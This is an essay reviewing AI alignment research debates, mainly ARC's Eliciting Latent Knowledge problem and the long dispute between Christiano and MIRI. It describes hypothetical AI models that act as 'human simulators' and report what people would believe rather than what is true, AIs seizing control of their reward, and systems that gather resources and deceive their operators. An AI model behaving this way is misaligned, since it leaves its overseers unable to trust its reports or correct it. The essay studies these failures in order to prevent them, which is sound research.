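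This returns the builder to the original problem, since people again have a model that predicts well and no reliable way to learn what it knows. Christiano and his coauthors didn't think this proved that ELK was impossible. They compared the situation to aliens sending us the code for a simulation of our universe. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover the rules themselves but only a few years to recognize which parts of the code correspond to everyday things. But nobody had described how to find those correspondences in every model people might receive.

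### Penalizing a reporter for looking too far ahead

The two reporters may give the same answers in training, but they calculate those answers differently. Christiano and his coauthors therefore tried to give the human simulator a higher training loss by adding penalties, including ones for complexity, computation time and inconsistent answers.

One of these penalties counts the reporter's own computation plus the predictor's computation up to the last fact the reporter uses. The human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last, while the direct translator can stop once the predictor has computed where the diamond is. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips much later. The direct translator can report the theft at once, but the human simulator has to wait to see whether a person will ever find out.

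The breaker describes a thief who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. At the moment of tampering, the predictor may not yet have worked out whether the theft will happen, but it may already be clear that no person will ever believe it happened. A reporter can then save work by saying the diamond is safe as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will stay or that people will think so. Training may favor this shortcut if it ever saves work there. The penalty puts a plain human simulator at a disadvantage but can still reward a dishonest reporter.

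### Unrealistic models and vague stories

Christiano and his coauthors acknowledge that no real network will consist of a single tidy Bayes net. But they argue that a predictor could reason this way about some things, and that a method meant for the worst case must still work when it does. Christiano adds that he has never seen an alignment method that works because a model is messy, so he doubts that one that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning. This is a good argument against relying on an algorithm that fails a simple case, but a much weaker argument that the algorithm will fail in practice. Training on easy questions might produce honest reporters in every network that anyone builds, and worst-case analysis would still reject it.

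A second objection is that nobody has defined "plausible". In theoretical computer science, the worst case might be a particular network of points and lines on which an algorithm runs slowly, and anyone can write it out in full, but nobody can write out a whole world. Rohin Shah said in the comments that he could always tell the same story, in which the model learns some unwanted pattern of thought that nobody anticipated. Christiano answered that a story has to include what the model is thinking and why that leads to disaster. He adds details until he finds a contradiction or becomes convinced that he could fill in the rest. He agreed that deciding when to stop takes discretion, and Shah said he did not think he could yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions. The method therefore relies heavily on its user's judgment. This matters less for the SmartVault, where the failures are obvious. In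 the discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the ELK report, Christiano said he did not need a precise definition of an unambiguous answer while every proposal still failed in obvious cases.

Christiano also pointed out that cryptographers began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually developed exact definitions. Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work on cryptography, said this comparison had made him more pessimistic and asked why it hadn't done the same for Christiano. Dai also asked whether Christiano would want "alignment proofs", similar to cryptographers' security proofs, before letting a system become potentially superintelligent.

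Christiano replied that when secure systems fail in practice, theorists could usually have described the attack beforehand, and that the main problem is that people don't give security enough priority. He also thought the comparison was loose, because alignment is more about not creating an adversary in the first place. Before using an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic, he would want proofs of whatever properties people could prove, and experiments designed to make it fail. But he conceded that reviewing cases where experts' analyses had been subtly wrong might make him more pessimistic. He suggested checking the security proof for SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers, and guessed that someone already knew of an important weakness in it, which would show that a proof can omit attacks theorists are able to foresee.

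### Whether the search becomes too narrow

Abram Demski defends the game in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He sees the builder and breaker as cooperating to map out which plans could work, and stresses that a breaker's story is not a prediction. A researcher who asks "what if the AI seizes control of its reward?" may not expect this to happen, but wants a plan that would still work if it did. Demski says the game also works with probabilities. If a plan needs at least one of ten coin flips to come up heads, the breaker can reasonably object that there is about a 0.1% chance of getting all tails. With a billion flips, the builder can ignore the objection.

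The commenter TurnTrout thought the game leads people to "repeatedly condition on speculative dangers" until they are exploring a tiny, contorted part of the solution space. In his example, a pretrained network is rewarded for approaching a diamond. A breaker says the network might come to care about the reward instead of the diamond, and researchers conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning can't work. TurnTrout preferred to ask which training conditions make the network care about the diamond and which make it care about the reward, and he thought experiments could already help narrow down the answer.

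Demski replied that the builder can answer with this kind of argument or run the test. TurnTrout accepted this and said he was criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it. They still partly disagreed, because Demski doubts that experiments on today's systems reveal much about far more capable ones. Demski has a point about systems that differ greatly from current ones, but TurnTrout's warning applies strongly to the version of the game in the ELK report, because there the builder can't answer a counterexample by showing that it is improbable.

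### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new strategies. A proposal could win if it overcame every counterexample ARC had listed so far. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC then gave new counterexamples to the winning approaches, so a prize did not mean that someone had solved the problem.

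One winning proposal relied on continuity. Suppose a thief raises a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could therefore penalize sudden changes in the answers when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the text but describes a very different world. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers suddenly too.

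Another group of winners proposed starting with a simple predictor, for which translation may be the easiest way to answer, and then strengthening it gradually while making only small changes to the reporter. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a model which is honest early in training will stay honest. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a completely new way of forecasting, since adding a human simulator for the new part may be simpler than learning to translate it.

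ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but most explored approaches it had already considered. This overlap suggests that the builder had few obvious strategies left. It is only weak evidence that no solution exists, because the contest lasted two months and most entrants started from the same report.

### ARC's work since the report

The ELK report predicted significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of progress within a year major enough to change the overall picture. The ELK prize produced new ideas and counterexamples, but neither a solution nor a convincing argument that none exists. A later reviewer of *ARC's first technical report* wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, ELK was still an open problem.

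ARC moved on to the more basic question of how to explain a network's behavior from its internal workings. In the SmartVault, an explanation of why the camera normally shows a diamond might help people notice when it shows one for a different reason. ARC calls this idea mechanistic anomaly detection. An ARC researcher wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that the idea was "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody had yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

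The more immediate goal is to predict how often a model will do something catastrophic. Testing it on random inputs is impractical if catastrophes are rare enough. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate the combined probability. Someone who knew about the three events could estimate each one separately, with about three million samples in total.

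ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that a good enough explanation always lets an algorithm do at least as well as random testing. In the time it takes to run a network k times, the algorithm should estimate the network's average output with a squared error of no more than the output's variance divided by k, which is what k random samples would give on average. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not fully defined. It roughly means that the estimate may never rely on unchecked inputs behaving like checked ones. The explanation can be as long as the network and as unreadable to people. ARC hopes to build it during training with a similar amount of compute, which would roughly double the compute the system needs.

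By 2026, ARC had an algorithm that beats random sampling for simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are much harder because training gives them structure. The same ARC researcher wrote that ARC did not fully understand even one nontrivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

Christiano returned as executive director that year. In *Returning to ARC*, he bets that all computational phenomena have good explanations and that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than a 50% chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. This is not directly comparable to his 2021 estimates, which were about whether a solution could be found at all. He still wants methods that would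 work even if training reliably produces models that only pursue reward. In the comments, he wrote that ARC couldn't yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that if the approach was going to fail, there was a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

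## What Christiano and MIRI argued about

Christiano and MIRI's researchers argued about method for years, and each side thought the other was avoiding the hard part of the problem. Their idealizations leave out different things:

| | Unbounded analysis | HCH | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it makes ideal | Computing power has no limit | Copies of a person are perfect and unlimited in number | An opponent can choose any plausible way for the trained model to work |
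| What it keeps realistic | Someone must be able to write out the whole program | Each person has ordinary abilities and little time | The computing budget, and people's limited knowledge |
| What counts as success | A program that would solve the problem on an impossibly large computer | Answers as good as the person's enlightened judgment | A competitive method that no plausible story defeats, or a simple case that defeats every method |
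| How it can mislead | It hides problems that come from limited computing power | Real copies are imperfect, and some thinking may not split into small pieces | It rejects methods that would work in practice, and misses failures that nobody imagines |

MIRI and Christiano differ most sharply over computing power. MIRI assumes unlimited computing power to find out whether anyone understands the problem at all. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues keep computing power limited, and their counterexample to AI-assisted science depends on that limit. They instead idealize the opponent, called the breaker, who can choose any possible predictor, however unlikely.

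The two methods still overlap. Christiano and his coauthors ask readers to imagine, for simplicity, that the SmartVault finds its plans by brute force and that its predictor lists every possible world. No real computer could do either. One of their counterexamples also begins with a reporter that draws every correct inference from a person's beliefs. They note that this would take too much computation and replace it with a reporter that makes the best inferences it can. This is much like Yudkowsky's advice about chess, except that they return to a limited computer before deciding whether a strategy fails.

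### Jessica Taylor's account

In 2017 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, described the dispute as being about which of two kinds of AI to work on. "Messy" AI comes from a search such as gradient descent, and nobody fully understands the result. "Principled" AI would follow a theory that people understand, something like probability theory. She treated MIRI's view as roughly that of Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Benya Fallenstein.

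Taylor thought both sides had the same basic worries. A highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, even a silly one like making paperclips, and whatever the goal, it would tend to gather resources and deceive its operators. The outcome that scores highest on a sensible-looking objective is usually strange and bad for people, and fixing one such failure tends to lead to another.

MIRI's case starts from the idea that when a question seems hopelessly confusing, it can help to ask what algorithm in a person's head would produce the confusion. Taylor's example is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work on free will. MIRI hoped to do the same for intelligence and arrive at an idealized algorithm. Minimax, the method in Shannon's outline of a chess program, is an idealized version of how people plan ahead in a game. Designers who approximate such an algorithm can explain why their system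 acts as it does. If they instead train a neural network to guess mathematical facts, they may get good guesses without learning anything about how to reason about facts nobody has proved. Soares confirmed to Taylor that these arguments were similar to some of his main reasons.

Christiano's case starts from his experience that technical problems usually turn out to be either solvable or impossible for a good reason. Taylor gives an example from statistics, where researchers can often guarantee that a model will do well if its training and test data come from the same source. They can't if the sources are clearly different, because nothing in the training data distinguishes a model that will generalize from one that won't. Christiano wanted either a solution to alignment or an obstacle as clear as this one.

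He also thought that safety researchers, as a small minority in AI, were unlikely to invent better AI than everyone else, so they should look for a way to turn whatever methods exist into equally capable aligned ones. If an unaligned system works because gradient descent improves its score on some measure of competence, they should try to build one in which gradient descent improves competence and alignment together. Christiano saw no clear argument that they needed a theory of ideal decision-making first. The success of deep learning also suggested to him that good reasoning might be as messy as biology, and easier for a machine to learn than for people to write down.

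Taylor found both cases at least somewhat compelling and thought the two programs might complement each other. MIRI's approach could produce an algorithm that reasons well but needs far too much computation, and Christiano's could train a practical system to approximate it. If Christiano's approach failed, she expected its generality to be the reason, since finding one good AI design may be far easier than making any design safe.

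Wei Dai was more pessimistic than either side. He argued that efficient aligned systems almost certainly exist among all possible programs, so researchers are unlikely to find a fundamental reason why nobody can build one. He thought aligned AI would probably just take longer and cost more for many messy reasons, and that a proof that one approach fails would rule out only a tiny part of the possible designs. This weakens Christiano's hope of learning something decisive from failure, though a clear obstacle for gradient descent would still matter a great deal while developers rely on it.

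Alignment research on the methods developers already use can also speed up the development of those methods. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the previous decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning as a result.

### Yudkowsky's 2018 critique

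Yudkowsky wrote his critique of iterated amplification in March 2018 and published it with Christiano's replies inserted in the text. He warned that he might be attacking his own misunderstanding of the plan.

Yudkowsky first challenged the claim that a team of aligned agents will be aligned. When he asked Christiano what a large amplified system would look like, Christiano described people who each live for one day and pass questions along without anyone seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. The man can't use the system to order the food he likes, because he doesn't know what the messages mean. Similarly, good people who each carry out one step of a computation can't make it serve good ends if none of them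 understands it.

Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus. He imagined people who each start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening, and asked how a tree of them could invent the method unless they were blindly running a smarter AI's program. If they were, their good intentions would not influence what that AI did.

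Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view, misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimization, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could carry out an unaligned search, and that amplification would then be "back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was over whether people can break up difficult thinking, and suggested settling it with experiments on simple tasks. He believed amplification could do things that seemed to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimization. His reply answers the general argument, but it doesn't explain what the people in Yudkowsky's example would actually do.

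Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, showed. Christiano used it as a model of amplification. The program searches ahead to find better moves than its network would choose alone, the network learns to predict those moves, and the improved network makes the next search better. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who won, which keeps the process aimed at winning. He imagined a network that improves its move a little if it runs for longer, but only up to a point. Training new networks to imitate the moves it settles on would not produce an ever stronger player, because there would be no outside check on whether they were improving. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an unlimited time. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected that people who each had only a little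 time would still reach good enough answers eventually.

Yudkowsky was most interested in imitating people exactly, because it would avoid a problem he called "X-and-only-X". For example, developers can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to send out radio signals. If they train a system only to pass the first check, it could have many other behaviors that the check doesn't detect. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have only the properties that person has.

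But exact imitation may take more ability than doing the task itself. An AI that plays Go exactly like the 19th-century master Shusaku would be harder to build than one that beats him. People are much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to imitate a person perfectly would already be a dangerous superintelligence, and that developers would need one before they could take the plan's first step.

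Christiano fully agreed that nobody could rely on perfect imitation, and said that his plan didn't. It depended on two other things:

- **Informed oversight:** a smarter overseer, with some access to the weaker agent's thinking, notices when an action has a harmful purpose.
- **Reliability:** developers find the situations in which an agent is likely to behave badly, prove that it won't, or understand its internal workings well enough to see why it won't.

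He considered both to be hard problems, and said that if either proved impossible he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

Giving up perfect imitation raised the question of how much safety would be lost. Yudkowsky would have trusted an AI that behaved exactly like a slightly less intelligent Christiano, but not one that merely seemed human to a human judge, because it could do anything the judge could not detect. Christiano replied that his imitations would "mess up all over the place" but would not pursue harmful ends, so a less capable copy would do worse work without becoming dangerous. This assumes that oversight and reliability succeed, so most of the safety in his plan depended on solving problems he had not yet solved, and very little on the AI's resemblance to a person.

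Yudkowsky also criticized a scheme he remembered from an earlier conversation. Developers would train a million different predictors, in the hope that at least one was honest, and test them against real people whenever the predictors disagreed. He estimated this might take 14 million samples, each requiring a person to think for a day. Christiano said he had offered the scheme as one possibility and had since become pessimistic about it, though he thought clever mathematics could greatly reduce the number of samples. Both rejected a millionfold slowdown, but Yudkowsky said he could accept a slowdown of something like 20 to 1, while Christiano thought even 10 to 1 was "almost totally doomed".

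Much of the dispute was about how to get the first trustworthy system. In a 2017 exchange, Yudkowsky argued that any learner powerful enough to predict complicated human judgments might contain a hostile intelligence, just as natural selection produced people with goals of their own. Christiano answered that people can build an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before they try to build one with an IQ of 200. He argued that the overseer would never be far behind, because gradient descent improves a model gradually. Buck Shlegeris guessed that Yudkowsky would reply that even the first dim but aligned system might require a learner powerful enough to be dangerous. Christiano thought that the first system could resemble existing AI, and that anyone who disagreed should be able to say what existing AI would fail to do.

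By the end of the 2018 critique, Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on more than its tone suggests. Christiano called the objections "legitimate difficulties" and largely accepted Yudkowsky's account of them. Yudkowsky thought the scheme could not produce a powerful aligned AI unless someone already had an aligned superintelligence. But he said he couldn't point to a MIRI paper that worked to align an advanced AI either, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

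### Whether agent foundations postpones the problem

Christiano ended his replies by criticizing MIRI. He expected agent foundations to help a little, but thought most of the core difficulties in his own plan would also come up in MIRI's, so working on tiling agents or decision theory looked to him like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". The main exception would be a plan to build advanced AI without large-scale machine learning, but he considered going without it a very serious handicap.

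At a MIRI workshop in November 2012, Christiano helped refine Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's original work for *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. In his essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he explains why he didn't give the subject priority. Suppose an AI has people's values and estimates every quantity at least as well as they do. The value of a ​possible successor is one of those quantities, so if the successor would share the AI's values, the AI will see that building it is probably good. He concludes that researchers will either solve the problem on the way to human-level AI or be able to leave it to that AI.

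One objection is that a long series of successors leaves many chances for a small error. Christiano thought the series would be short, because ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by more than 13, and by then the original work is obsolete. Each version can also watch the next one operate. A dangerous error would have to change a system's goals while leaving its behavior almost the same, and he thought designers could avoid an error that specific. He also didn't think an agent needs to prove that its own reasoning is sound, a requirement that causes trouble for tiling agents because of Löb's theorem. People trust themselves because of their track record, and they can treat their own past judgments as strong evidence, which new facts may still outweigh.

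The argument assumes an AI that already has the right values. One respondent saw this assumption as the main point of disagreement, because it wasn't clear that anyone could build a first system that was both powerful enough and known to be aligned. In a separate discussion of the tiling work, its defenders conceded that solving the Löb problem might not bring anyone closer to safe AI. They valued the problem as a starting point because researchers can at least tell whether a proof is valid.

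Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy, assessed MIRI's program in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017). "Highly reliable agent design" was MIRI's name for much of its agent-foundations research. Dewey found no case in which anyone had used a complete theoretical description of this kind to fix or prevent a problem in a real AI system. He gave the research about a 20% chance of significantly helping to build aligned AI if it matured and researchers did little else. He lowered this to about 10% because he found learning from human reasoning more promising, largely due to Christiano's writing. He still wanted someone to fund the work, because few others would.

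In the comments, Christiano argued that both programs must break thinking into small, trustworthy steps. MIRI's requirement was stricter, because its steps had to be simple enough for a computer chip, while his had to be simple enough for a person. He concluded that a solution to agent foundations would also solve amplification, but not the reverse. A commenter replied that MIRI's solution might require an agent to search for whatever scores highest on its utility function, an exact numerical measure of what it wants. This wouldn't help a person in Christiano's tree, because people don't have such a function. This is a gap in Christiano's argument, although the two programs may still share many problems.

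Soares answered for MIRI in the same discussion, comparing early mistakes in AI design to a choice the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this still causes security holes. He thought a way of directing an AI's thinking would be particularly hard to improvise late in a project. MIRI didn't expect each of its research problems to correspond to a particular disaster. It studied reasoning about unproved mathematical facts, for example, because any system that reasons realistically about the world will have to do it.

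In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), Christiano said MIRI believed that his proposals only "pushed around the core difficulty", but he still didn't accept that anyone had shown there was such a core. He considered a few failed attempts weak evidence, because many technical problems seem hopeless at first but are solved after ten years of work. He put the chance of solving alignment on paper in advance at one in three or better, and guessed that MIRI would put it close to zero.

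They also disagreed about how much today's researchers have to solve. MIRI worried about whether an aligned AI's successors would stay aligned. Christiano wanted to leave the next generation, which he expected to be mostly AIs, in roughly as good a position as people are in now. He compared this to breeding a friendly animal slightly smarter than a person, which could then help breed the next one. MIRI expected friendliness to break down as intelligence increased, and Christiano said the two sides had made little progress on this point.

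### The 2021 argument over the word "strange"

The original version of *My research methodology* called egregious misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". Yudkowsky found this description bizarre, because he and Christiano agreed that such misalignment was the default result of optimizing for almost anything. He worried that a newcomer at an AI company would conclude that a model becomes dangerous only if someone adds unusual code to it.

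Christiano changed the wording but defended the idea. If opening a compressed file caused a computer to record every keystroke and send it to a stranger, he would call that a strange failure that careless software might allow but well-written software should always prevent. He also denied that trying to build useful AI will turn out the same way as optimizing for almost anything. Another commenter made the similar point that most possible bridge designs would collapse, but the bridges engineers build rarely do. The response was that nobody could yet sketch an AI design that wouldn't fail.

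Much of this disagreement was about which cases to count, and both men could be right about that. But Christiano said they also disagreed on substance. He was far more optimistic than Yudkowsky about new alignment techniques, and thought this might account for a 25 to 50% reduction in the total risk. More of the gap came from his belief that "winging it" would probably work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely.

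### MIRI and the ELK report

The worst-case method resembles Yudkowsky's 2015 "methodology of foreseeable difficulties", which looks for the problems an AI design will predictably run into as it becomes more capable. Christiano and colleagues list three differences. They care more about the daily process of research than its underlying philosophy, they are more willing to use "weird" counterexamples that are plausible but unlikely, and they do not claim that their method is necessary for aligning powerful AI.

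After years of argument over method, Christiano and MIRI had arrived at nearly the same problem. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" credits MIRI's researchers with taking an interest in ontology identification long before Christiano and his coauthors did, and they considered calling the report "narrow ontology identification". The report describes an earlier discussion by Yudkowsky as containing essentially the same counterexample as the human simulator. Yudkowsky had concentrated on mistakes in the training data, whereas Christiano and his coauthors assumed perfect data and asked why training might still produce the wrong reporter.

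Christiano and MIRI disagreed about whether solving ELK would be enough. In 2022 Soares reviewed several research plans by writing his side of imaginary conversations with their supporters. For ELK he imagined talking to Ryan Greenblatt, because Christiano had been on vacation when Soares last tried to understand the proposal. Soares expected a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not.

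Soares thought ELK would fail at that point for two reasons. First, the new abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as most human technology came from culture and not from genetic changes. Developers could then find it hard to train the bad behavior away. Second, the AI might invent concepts that the reporter couldn't interpret. He imagined scientists who scan the brains of mammals as they evolve and decode the visual system, but whose tools are of little use once one species starts doing abstract mathematics. A reporter that did keep up would have to be very capable itself, and developers would need a way to keep it honest through the same sudden change.

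Christiano replied that this was too vague to help. ARC already considered abilities that extend far beyond training, such as longer chains of logical deduction or learning by trial and error after deployment, and asked whether a given alignment method would extend with them. If it wouldn't, ARC added the gap to its list of problems. He also disagreed that the reporter would have to decode an alien mind from outside, because ARC planned to update the reporter along with the model. Each small step of training would then start with an honest reporter and only have to keep it honest. This is a good answer for changes that gradient descent makes, but it doesn't cover abilities a model picks up in other ways. Christiano had considered several of those and said some posed real problems, though none seemed fatal.

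John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose plan Soares had reviewed more favorably, objected that stating the problem concretely might itself be the hard part. Researchers who work only on failures they can already describe could then miss the most important one. Christiano answered that a concrete story doesn't have to be formal. He compared Wentworth's view, in what he admitted was an unfair summary, to telling a cryptographer not to fix a known way of intercepting messages because the real danger is unknown attacks. If several promising approaches had failed for the same obscure reason, he would have suspected a deeper problem. But the existing approaches all failed in ways he could already describe, so he saw no pattern that needed a sharp left turn to explain it.
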